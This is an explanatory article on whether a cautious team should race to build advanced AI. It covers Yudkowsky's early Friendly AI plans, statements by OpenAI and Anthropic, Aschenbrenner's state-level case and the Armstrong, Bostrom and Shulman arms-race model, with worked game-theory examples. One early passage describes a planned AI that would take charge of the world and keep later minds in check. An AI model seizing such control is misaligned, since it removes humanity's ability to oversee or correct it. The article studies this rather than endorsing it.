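# Should a cautious team race to build advanced AI first? What the formal models show about the risk of catastrophe

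## Background: the early argument for building safe AI first, and the game theory used to test it

The race-to-safety argument is that a cautious team should try to build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) first, because otherwise a less cautious team would. Its proponents worry about catastrophe risk, the probability that the first powerful AI causes a disaster that harms everyone, including its builders. The argument took shape in the early 2000s in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small American non-profit he founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Researchers later tested the argument with game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

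### From hastening the singularity to Friendly AI

In this literature, the singularity is the moment when minds more intelligent than human ones first appear. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom used "singularity hypothesis" for the idea that AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in days rather than years.

The Institute's founders at first wanted to bring that moment about as quickly as possible because, by the Institute's later account, they assumed that a greater intelligence would also have a better morality. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) attributed the idea to a "huge philosophical blunder" he had made at sixteen, when he thought it enough to create a powerful self-improving system and "wave it cheerily on its way". The Institute dates its change of direction to around 2003, although Yudkowsky's book-length report of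 2001 already treats an AI's goodwill as something engineers have to design. Wei Dai argued against the Institute's plans from 2004 on. In the discussion of his *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he says the Institute first planned to build AI as fast as possible, expecting it to have good values by default, and later planned to build a Friendly AI that would take charge of the world.

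The introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) required that the AI keep benefiting people after it has improved itself far past human ability, so its designers cannot rely on it being weak or believing something false. The idea of a race comes from what Yudkowsky believed about the first such AI and the other people who might build it, rather than from this definition.

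### Why the order of arrival mattered

Yudkowsky expected the first AI above human level to have a different kind of power from any group of people. He wrote that humanity's destiny would "very probably fall into the hands of a self-modifying AI". He also doubted that several such AIs could divide the world among themselves. He argued that most new AIs would be harmless, but that if they kept appearing, one would eventually be an aggressor that swallowed every neighbour without a perfect defence. He therefore thought it likely that a Friendly AI, if it came first, would become a kind of operating system for the Solar System and keep later minds from doing harm. He offered this as a prediction that new facts could overturn, and he left the decision to the AI.

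Computing power kept growing, following Moore's Law, which made AI easier to build but didn't make it easier to build a Friendly one. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence a researcher needs to create AI as a line sinking slowly towards a row of peaks, which represent the best existing projects. AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak. If the line sinks much further, less able people can build AI too. So he concluded in 2001 that Friendly AI should come shortly after AI first becomes feasible, when, he hoped, the builders would still be clever enough to get it right.

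Three years later Yudkowsky framed the same idea as a deadline. His project had to find money and people, solve the technical problems and set a Friendly AI running, all "before anyone else throws something together that only does recursive self-improvement". He worried less about terrorists than about "brilliant young well-intentioned" university researchers with venture capital, who he thought were far more likely to get there first and whose failure would be just as complete. He thought any one dabbler would probably fail, but there were plenty of them.

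In 2001 he thought a careful project could keep up with careless rivals. He expected even a project in a great hurry to spend at least ten times fewer programmer-hours on Friendliness than on the rest of the AI, so a rival that skipped it would gain little speed, less than it might gain from better funding or better researchers. The exception was a great excess of computing power, which would let programmers breed an AI by directed evolution instead of designing it. Friendliness would then become the largest part of the work, and a project that "cheated" by leaving it out would finish ahead of the others. Under those conditions, he wrote, humanity might survive with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". In this scenario, taking care slows a project down and the danger grows with the number of competitors, which is close to the mechanism that *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom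 and Shulman, 2013) turned into a formal model.

The 2001 report also contains an early example of competition limiting the time for safety checks. Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI slows its own growth whenever the programmers fall behind in checking it. In his example, an AI that had made 50,000 unchecked improvements would stop seeking further growth and call the programmers, and at 51,000 it would halt until they came. But he added that the ascent should be fast enough to give careless projects no significant advantage, and faster if the lead was shorter.

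Yudkowsky rejected both relinquishment and regulation as alternatives. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed in 2000 that humanity give up such technologies altogether. Yudkowsky answered that humanity could not make this decision as a single group. A ban in most countries would leave AI first to the nations that ignored it, then to factions, and eventually to a lone hacker. He expected regulators to enforce whatever rules sounded plausible to a committee, and he trusted the cleverest researchers more. He also thought that people weigh these choices badly. They may prefer a 5% chance of no human extinction risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk to a fixed 20% risk, even though the first option has a total risk of 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90).

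The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the figures. Suppose the hopeful option is a ban and the certain 20% is the risk from a careful project. The ban is then safer if its chance of success is above 78%. If the careful project carries a 60% risk, a one-in-three chance of the ban succeeding is enough.

Some advice in the same writings weighs against racing. In 2001 the Institute wanted both to build its own Friendly AI and to persuade other projects to adopt the approach. In 2004 Yudkowsky made it a design goal to give people no motive to fight over the first AI. Its programmers were to build in the wishes of all humanity rather than their own, so two careful projects that did this might have no reason to fight. He wrote, "A determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate on the Prisoner's Dilemma," a game the example below illustrates.

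Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. This time he put the warning at the very start, writing in the draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He also called not building a hostile AI in the first place "excellent advice". The chapter distinguishes majoritarian strategies, which need most people in some large group to cooperate, from local ones, which need only enough talent and money in one place. A race to build Friendly AI is a local strategy, and much of its appeal is that nobody has to win a vote or sign a treaty.

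Yudkowsky no longer thinks it matters who wins the race. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, rejects racing outright on a page titled *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* On this view, researchers understand their systems so poorly that good intentions make no difference to the result.

### The argument in five premises

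The early writings add up to an argument with five premises.

1. Someone will build powerful AI, whatever any single team decides.
2. The first powerful AI settles the outcome for everyone.
3. Teams differ in how careful they are, so catastrophe risk depends on which of them wins.
4. A careful team can win and stay careful while it does so.
5. The careful team's entry does not make the other teams less careful.

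If all five hold, a careful team lowers the risk of catastrophe by joining the race. People still make a shorter version of this argument. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among common objections to a slowdown, the worry that if careful companies hold back "the reckless ones will get there first".

Yudkowsky argued at length for the first three premises. He defended the fourth, that a careful team can win without becoming careless, by estimating that Friendliness would add little time. He gave much less attention to the fifth, that the team's rivals will not react, perhaps because he attributed their carelessness to poor understanding, which his own work could only improve. Most of the formal models largely assume the first three premises and challenge the last two.

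Critics of the Institute have raised both points without using mathematics. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai doubts that a small team working fast and in secret could check its design well enough. He points out that cryptographers have published security proofs that any expert could check, and still found years later that some assumption was wrong.

The Institute's own history is ambiguous about how rivals react. Shane Legg learned of the idea of human-level AI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel. One commenter replies that DeepMind probably never saw the Institute as a competitor, so the plan to build Friendly AI provoked nobody. But the commenter also grants that Yudkowsky's loud warnings about powerful AI probably brought it closer.

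### Nash equilibrium in a race between two teams

A small example with invented numbers shows what the models add. Two equally able teams, A and B, each choose between careful and hasty work. A careful team's AI never causes a disaster, while a hasty team's AI causes one 30% of the time. If both teams make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one is hasty, that team always finishes first.

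In game theory, the teams are called players, and the value of an outcome to a player is its payoff. In this example, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI comes first and works, 0.2 if the rival's AI comes first and works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If both teams are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.60. If both are hasty, the chance of avoiding disaster is 70%, so each can expect 0.7 × 0.60, or 0.42. If only one is hasty, it can expect 0.7 × 1, or 0.70, and its careful rival can expect 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14.

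| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 0.60, B 0.60 | A 0.14, B 0.70 |
| **A is hasty** | A 0.70, B 0.14 | A 0.42, B 0.42 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B is careful, A's best response is haste, since 0.70 beats 0.60. If B is hasty, A's best response is still haste, since 0.42 beats 0.14. The same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. The only one here is for both teams to be hasty. Both would be better off if both were careful, but neither gains by becoming careful alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the other until neither gains by trimming further.

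The result depends on how much each team minds losing to the other. Enmity, *e*, is what a team loses when its rival succeeds safely, so its payoff in that case is 1 − *e* (above, *e* was 0.8). Against a careful rival, the expected payoff is 1 − *e*/2 for care and 0.7 for haste, so haste is better only if *e* is greater than 0.6. Below that level, care by both teams is also a Nash equilibrium. Haste by both remains an equilibrium if *e* is above zero, because a careful team always loses to a hasty one. Which equilibrium occurs then depends on whether the teams trust each other. Yudkowsky's determined altruist, with an *e* of zero, has no reason to cut safety, but cannot make the other team careful.

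The example also tests the last two premises. If B is the only team, it gets a payoff of 1 from being careful and only 0.7 from rushing, so it is careful and the risk of catastrophe is zero. If A then enters because it does not trust B, with *e* again at 0.8, both teams cut safety and the risk rises to 30%. The premise that rivals do not react is false here, because B would have been careful if A had stayed out.

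Suppose instead that B does not believe in the danger, so it is hasty whatever A does. If A enters and stays careful, it always loses, and the risk stays at 30%. A lowers the risk only if it can win while staying careful. If it had an even chance of winning this way, it would halve the risk to 15%.

### Conflict of aims and disagreement in judgement

Both teams in the example know that haste carries a 30% risk, but they cut safety because each wants to win. Arms-race models describe conflicts of aims like this one.

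A group can also make bad decisions when its members all want the same thing. Suppose several laboratories care only about the good of humanity and do not mind which of them succeeds. Each has to judge whether a new system is safe enough to switch on, and any one of them can switch it on alone. Their estimates will differ, so the most optimistic laboratory effectively decides for all of them. Philosophers call a group's tendency to act too often in this situation the unilateralist's curse. More laboratories make the problem worse, because each one increases the chance that at least one is too optimistic.

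The two problems have different remedies. Teams whose aims conflict can share the prize or build trust, which lowers the enmity in the example. Neither step helps honest people who misjudge a danger. They would do better to hear one another's estimates before anyone acts.

The well-intentioned researchers whom Yudkowsky feared in 2004 mostly belong to this group, since he thought their judgement was poor. A cautious team that trusts its own design is also relying on an estimate. Dai makes this criticism of the Institute, and calls it lucky that Yudkowsky's designs fell well short of working. If they had almost worked, he thinks, the Institute itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

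## The case for a cautious team in the race

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, have both justified their work with a version of the race-to-safety argument. Unlike the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which never came close to building a powerful AI, they might build one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has applied the argument to states. The two companies also claim that a cautious team can do good without winning, an idea the early texts hardly mention.

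### How OpenAI and Anthropic make the argument

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Given that, he said it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v Altman*, a collection from the two men's later court case. A month after sending it, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

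The emails also show a second motive. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis of Google-owned DeepMind could create one. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This fear differs from catastrophe risk because such a dictatorship could come about even if the AI worked perfectly.

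OpenAI's public announcement was milder and did not mention a race. OpenAI (2015) wrote that nobody could easily predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". In its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI argued more directly that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

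The Charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This follows from the argument for racing, because a cautious team races when it expects a careless winner, and if the likely winner is careful, another competitor only adds pressure. OpenAI cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but Altman (2026) does not repeat it in *Our principles*. He writes instead that no AI lab "can ensure a good future alone", and expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

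Anthropic makes its most compact statement of the case in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave. The company admits that it is building what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". The argument depends heavily on that condition, which Anthropic's chief executive treats as met. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable".

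Amodei (2026) also explains, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, why he thinks it matters who builds advanced AI. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On his account, two teams building equally capable systems could run very different risks.

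Amodei says Anthropic has always tried to put caution ahead of speed, but in September 2026 he argued that this was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asks the whole industry to slow down. He still wants careful companies at the frontier, and maintains that not building AI at all either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

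### Aschenbrenner's argument about states

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published the essay *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, an alliance of democracies led by the United States takes the place of the cautious team, and China takes the place of the careless rival. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He argues that a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the technological lead that let the American-led coalition defeat Iraq's army in a hundred-hour ground war in 1991.

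Aschenbrenner's case for racing on safety grounds rests on the size of the lead. He expects an "intelligence explosion", a short period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He thinks the leader may need to pause for about six months during this period to check that the systems are safe, and may also need to use much of its computing power for safety research. A country two years ahead can do this without losing its lead. He thinks a country only two months ahead, which cannot, would "almost certainly race", and he expects that its victory would be ruinous even if it finished first.

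He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that the arms-control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme could win everything, and each side would fear that the other had started one. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

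The argument is weakest on how the cautious team gets its lead. Aschenbrenner expects China to mount a full effort once it sees rapid American progress, enormous data centres and soaring AI revenues. He also warns that China could steal the key methods from poorly guarded American laboratories and then move faster by taking less care. American progress may therefore draw China into the race and supply some of the methods it needs. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that the essay's forecasts have been more accurate on computing and energy than on political coalitions. He also thinks that later research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems weakens the essay's optimism about safety.

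Politicians make the argument with less attention to safety. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei asked for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw the proposal as a way to preserve American dominance.

### What a cautious team could achieve

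The most obvious benefit is that the cautious team wins, so the first powerful AI is a safer one. The other benefits these writers claim are safety research, better industry norms and better laws. A team could provide these three even if it came second.

Anthropic's most detailed argument for building "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, is that safety researchers need to study them. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls this need a major reason for the company's existence. Large models differ from small ones in ways that researchers cannot predict, so a safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Some methods only work on large models, such as Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge them. The most serious dangers may appear only when systems are close to human level. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous,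 Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers who want to examine a model's inner workings or change its training need to develop it themselves.

Under this argument, a team has to be near the front but does not have to be first. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only when publicly available systems had narrowed the gap. It also said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. But the frontier keeps moving, so a team that needs frontier models for its research has to keep up with its rivals for as long as the research lasts. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, says that the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to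 frontier technology", and lists a shortage of computing power and a failed training run among the threats to that work. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies through its safety research.

Amodei calls the benefit to norms a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be careful and still make money, and its competitors then have to match its precautions. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is some evidence that a careful company can influence a rival. But Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so it may have been moving that way already.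 A rival that agrees to let evaluators in also may not agree to delay a model, which would cost it much more.

Laws could constrain developers that norms do not. Lawmakers may take a frontier company's warnings more seriously than those of outsiders, because the company knows what the systems can do. One goal of Anthropic's safety roadmap is a path for policymakers to manage AI risks across the industry. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei wants to begin with laws that make every frontier company disclose its safety practices. He is less sure that governments can act in time, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he describes political institutions as very slow. He also acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

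### The break-even win probability

The benefit of winning is the easiest to express in numbers. The inequality below is simple bookkeeping, not a published theorem, and it needs four quantities:

- *r*₀ is the catastrophe risk if the cautious team stays out.
- *r*₁ is the risk if the team enters and a rival wins.
- *q* is the risk if the cautious team itself wins.
- *p* is the cautious team's chance of winning.

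If the team enters, it wins with probability *p* and the risk is then *q*. With probability 1 − *p* a rival wins and the risk is *r*₁. The total risk after entry is therefore *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*₁, which equals *r*₁ − *p*(*r*₁ − *q*). Entry lowers the risk if this total is less than *r*₀. When *r*₁ is greater than *q*, rearranging gives the condition

*p* > (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*₁ − *q*).

The right-hand side is the break-even win probability, the lowest chance of winning at which entry does no harm on balance.

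Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% without the cautious team. Its entry makes the rivals hurry a little, so the risk if one of them wins is 35%. The team's own risk is 10%. Entry then lowers the risk by 20 percentage points if the team wins and raises it by 5 points if it loses. Because the reduction is four times the increase, the team needs a 20% chance of winning to break even. The table shows what happens when one of the estimates changes. The last column gives the total risk for a team whose actual chance of winning is 30%.

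| Situation | *r*₀ | *r*₁ | *q* | Break-even *p* | Total risk if *p* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals hurry a little | 30% | 35% | 10% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Rivals hurry more | 30% | 42% | 10% | 37.5% | 32.4% |
| The team is less safe than it thinks | 30% | 35% | 25% | 50% | 32.0% |

With the first set of numbers, the team lowers the risk by 2.5 points. With the other two sets, it raises the risk by about as much, even though it is safer than any of its rivals.

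The team also has to be safer than the world would have been without it. If its entry makes the rivals more dangerous and *q* is at least *r*₀, the break-even probability is 100% or more, so no chance of winning is good enough. A team that compares itself only with the rivals it now faces can miss this. If its *q* is 32% and their risk is 35%, it would correctly consider itself the safest competitor, but the risk was 30% before it joined.

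The same formula applies to a company that is already in the race and is thinking of leaving, with *r*₀ now the risk if it leaves. The argument for racing is probably stronger for a leading company today than it was at its founding, because its chance of winning is higher and its rivals may not slow down much if it leaves. If its entry sped them up, that has already happened. The company can therefore be right to stay even if it was wrong to enter.

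### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality has no term for time. A new team brings money and talent into the field, and its discoveries may help others, so powerful AI may arrive earlier. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels could "greatly reduce the risk", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*. If he is right, losing a year of that work makes every team more dangerous, including the cautious one. If earlier arrival adds 3 points to both *r*₁ and *q* in the first example, making them 38% and 13%, the break-even probability rises from 20% to 32%.

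People who estimate *r*₀ can also overlook the chance that nobody would have built the AI. Altman's email and Anthropic's "calculated bet" both leave it out. If the 30% is the risk once somebody builds powerful AI, and there was a one-in-five chance that nobody would have built it without the cautious team, *r*₀ is 24%. If the team's entry then makes it certain that somebody will build it, the break-even probability in the first example rises to 44%.

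A cautious team could lower the total risk without winning, by making its rivals safer. If its published research, its example and the laws it supports cut *r*₁ to 28%, the total risk falls even if the team is certain to lose. This is the strongest reply to anyone who doubts that a small, careful company can win. But it holds only if the help the team gives its rivals outweighs the pressure it puts on them, and the developers' statements contain no estimate of either.

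These writers also care about things other than catastrophe risk. Amodei points to diseases that AI might cure sooner, and Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship with a perfectly obedient AI. Someone could support a cautious team's entry for these reasons even while accepting that it raises the risk of catastrophe, but that would no longer be an argument from safety.

### What the estimates depend on

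The difference *r*₁ − *r*₀ depends on how rivals react. Musk helped to found OpenAI because he thought Google's Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously. One commenter on the published emails argues that this intensified a race in which DeepMind previously had no real competition. If that is right, OpenAI's entry made *r*₁ − *r*₀ large. A team that joins a crowded field may change its rivals' behaviour less, although it also has less chance of winning. Researchers use arms-race games and models of cautious entry to study when rivals respond by cutting safety.

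A team can misjudge its own risk, *q*. Anthropic describes three kinds of scenario, where making advanced AI safe is fairly easy, difficult but achievable, or essentially impossible. The case for racing is strongest in the middle one, where careful work makes a large difference. If safety is easy, the rivals' risk is also low, so there is little to gain by racing. If safety is essentially impossible, *q* is no lower than *r*₀, and Anthropic says its job would be to raise the alarm. It says the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The teams that enter will also tend to be those that rate their own safety most highly, a problem studied in work on the unilateralist's curse.

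Competition can also raise *q*, because a team may improve its chance of winning by taking less care. The strength of this pressure depends on how much care slows a team down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures have too small an effect on that race to matter, and that it is uncertain whether they help or hurt. If care does slow a team down, a well-meaning team has to weigh its chance of winning against the risk from its own system. In the first example, a team with a 15% chance of winning falls short of the 20% it needs. Suppose it could raise its chance to 40% by cutting some of its precautions. The total risk would then be below 30% only if the team's own risk stayed under 22.5%. The team would have to know how dangerous its system was to within a few percentage points while hurrying to finish it.

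## The arms-race model: how more teams and more knowledge reduce safety

The break-even calculation requires a guess at how rivals will react. Armstrong and colleagues instead derived the reaction from a model in which each team decides how much safety to give up, knowing that its rivals face the same decision. The risk of catastrophe follows from all the teams' choices. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued the model as a technical report in October 2013, and a journal version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. Shulman worked on the model while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that first made the case for racing.

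### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could work if it took no precautions. Capabilities are independent random numbers between 0 and *μ*, the capability range, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

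Suppose team A has a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.9, while team B has a capability of 1.1 and a safety level of 0.5. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6. B wins although it is the weaker team, and there is an even chance of disaster.

As in the earlier two-team example, a team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely (where *e* is enmity), and 0 if there is a disaster.

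A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If *μ* is 10, this is a tenth of the capability range and seldom changes who wins. If *μ* is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat any fully careful rival by dropping its precautions. When *μ* is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take almost no precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes *μ* as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

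Armstrong and colleagues solved the model under three assumptions about what teams know when they choose: no team's capability, only their own, or every team's.

### When no team knows any capability

Armstrong and colleagues thought the case in which teams do not know their own capability was close to the state of AI research at the time. Organisations knew what money and knowledge they had, but nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would solve it.

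Since no team has information that distinguishes it from the others, they all choose the same *s* in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

The benefit is that the team now wins some races it would have narrowly lost, those in which its capability is less than *ε* below its best rival's. The chance of this is *ε*/*μ*, whatever the rival's capability. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so each extra win is worth the difference, *es*. The expected benefit is therefore *εes*/*μ*.

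The cost is that the team would have won 1/*n* of the races anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster in those. This cost is *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so when *μ* is at least *en*, every team is fully careful and the risk is zero. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

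Adding teams reduces the downside of cutting safety, because a team that seldom wins has little to lose by making its victories more dangerous. It doesn't increase the reward, since the chance of overtaking the best rival is always *ε*/*μ*.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, *x*, can adjust its safety to it, so the equilibrium is a rule, *s*(*x*), that gives a safety level for each possible capability. If more capable teams still get higher scores under this rule, a team wins when all of its *n* − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (*x*/*μ*)ⁿ⁻¹.

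Suppose again that the team cuts its safety by *ε*. More capable rivals also take more precautions, which holds their scores down. If safety rises with capability at rate *s*′, scores rise by only 1 − *s*′ for each unit of capability. The team therefore overtakes every rival whose capability is higher than its own by up to *ε*/(1 − *s*′), a wider range than *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by this capability gap times (*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻²/*μ*ⁿ⁻¹, and each extra win is again worth *es*.

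The cost is *ε* times the chance of winning anyway, or *ε*(*x*/*μ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting benefit equal to cost and cancelling the common factors leaves

*es*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *s*′) = *x*.

A rule in which safety is proportional to capability, *s* = *kx*, solves this equation if *ek*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*. The equilibrium is therefore

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. It is convenient to call the denominator *T*, because it is also a threshold. Teams with a capability of *T* or more are fully careful, and weaker teams cut safety in proportion to how weak they are. With two teams and an enmity of 1, *T* is 2, so a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75. With five teams *T* is 5, and the same team chooses 0.3.

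The probability of disaster is the average of 1 − *s*(*x*) over the winner's possible capabilities. If *μ* is less than *T*, no team is ever fully careful. The winner's capability averages *nμ*/(*n* + 1), so the risk is 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*T*). If *μ* is at least *T*, the risk is (*T*/*μ*)ⁿ/(*n* + 1), where (*T*/*μ*)ⁿ is the chance that every team is below the threshold and 1/(*n* + 1) is the average risk when that happens.

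### When every team knows every capability

When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and the pressure on it comes from the runner-up. Let Δ be the difference between their capabilities. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, which gives a payoff of at most *s* − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, that is, if *s* is at most Δ/*e*.

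The leader therefore chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if its lead is longer than *e*. When the enmity is below 1, lower levels of safety can also meet the definition of a Nash equilibrium, but only if the runner-up picks a safety level at which it would rather lose than win. The formula gives the highest level that works. Teams further back have a larger gap to close, so they add no pressure of their own.

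With *n* teams, the average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1). If *μ* is less than *e*, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)). If *μ* is larger, some leads are longer than the leader needs, and the formula needs an added term, (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ). More teams raise the risk here because the leading teams tend to be closer together. When *μ* is 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams but only 0.33 with five.

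### What the formulas give

The table shows the probability of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, meaning a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises down every column and, except for a near-tie in the last row, from left to right. The number of teams matters more than what they know about each other. Going from two teams to five adds at least 25 percentage points, while making the teams' privately known capabilities public adds at most 8.

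The zero in the first row depends on *μ*. Two uninformed teams are fully careful whenever *μ* is at least 2, and three are whenever it is at least 3. Adding a third team raises the risk from 0 to 33% here only because the example sets *μ* at exactly 2. If *μ* were 3, the risk would stay at 0.

Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is always the safest condition, and called the effect of knowledge "the curse of too much information". A team that does not know its position bases its precautions on an average race. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut precautions. Where uninformed teams would already be fully careful, as in the top left of the table, knowledge can only make some teams less safe.

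### Where more teams or more knowledge make the race safer

The results on numbers and on knowledge both have exceptions, and each depends on how teams respond to being weak.

Suppose teams know only their own capabilities, *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 5. The risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The threshold *T* rises from 1.5 to 3, so any given team is more likely to cut its safety when there are five. But the risk depends only on the safety of the winner, which is the strongest team. The chance that the strongest team is below the threshold falls slightly, from 9% (0.3²) to 7.8% (0.6⁵). When it is below, the strongest of five teams tends to be close to the threshold and so nearly fully careful. The average risk in those races drops from a third to a sixth, which accounts for most of the fall in overall risk.

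The improvement reverses after four teams. Each added team raises *T* by another 0.5, and the risk given by the formula rises from its minimum of 1.25% at four teams back to 2.6% at seven and to 10% at nine. The effect also appears only in races that are already fairly safe. At this enmity, five teams are safer than two only if *μ* is above about 3.8, where the risk is around 5% either way. The effect disappears if capabilities are public. With the same *e* and *μ*, going from two teams to five then raises the risk from 9.7% to 21.9%. Armstrong and colleagues mention dividing teams as a possible policy, but they think it would help only in very specific situations, and the divided teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

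The exception on knowledge covers more ground. Take two teams with an *e* of 0.5 and a *μ* of 0.4. The risk is 82% if each knows only its own capability, but 73% if both know both. (If neither knows anything it is 60%, so ignorance is still safest.)

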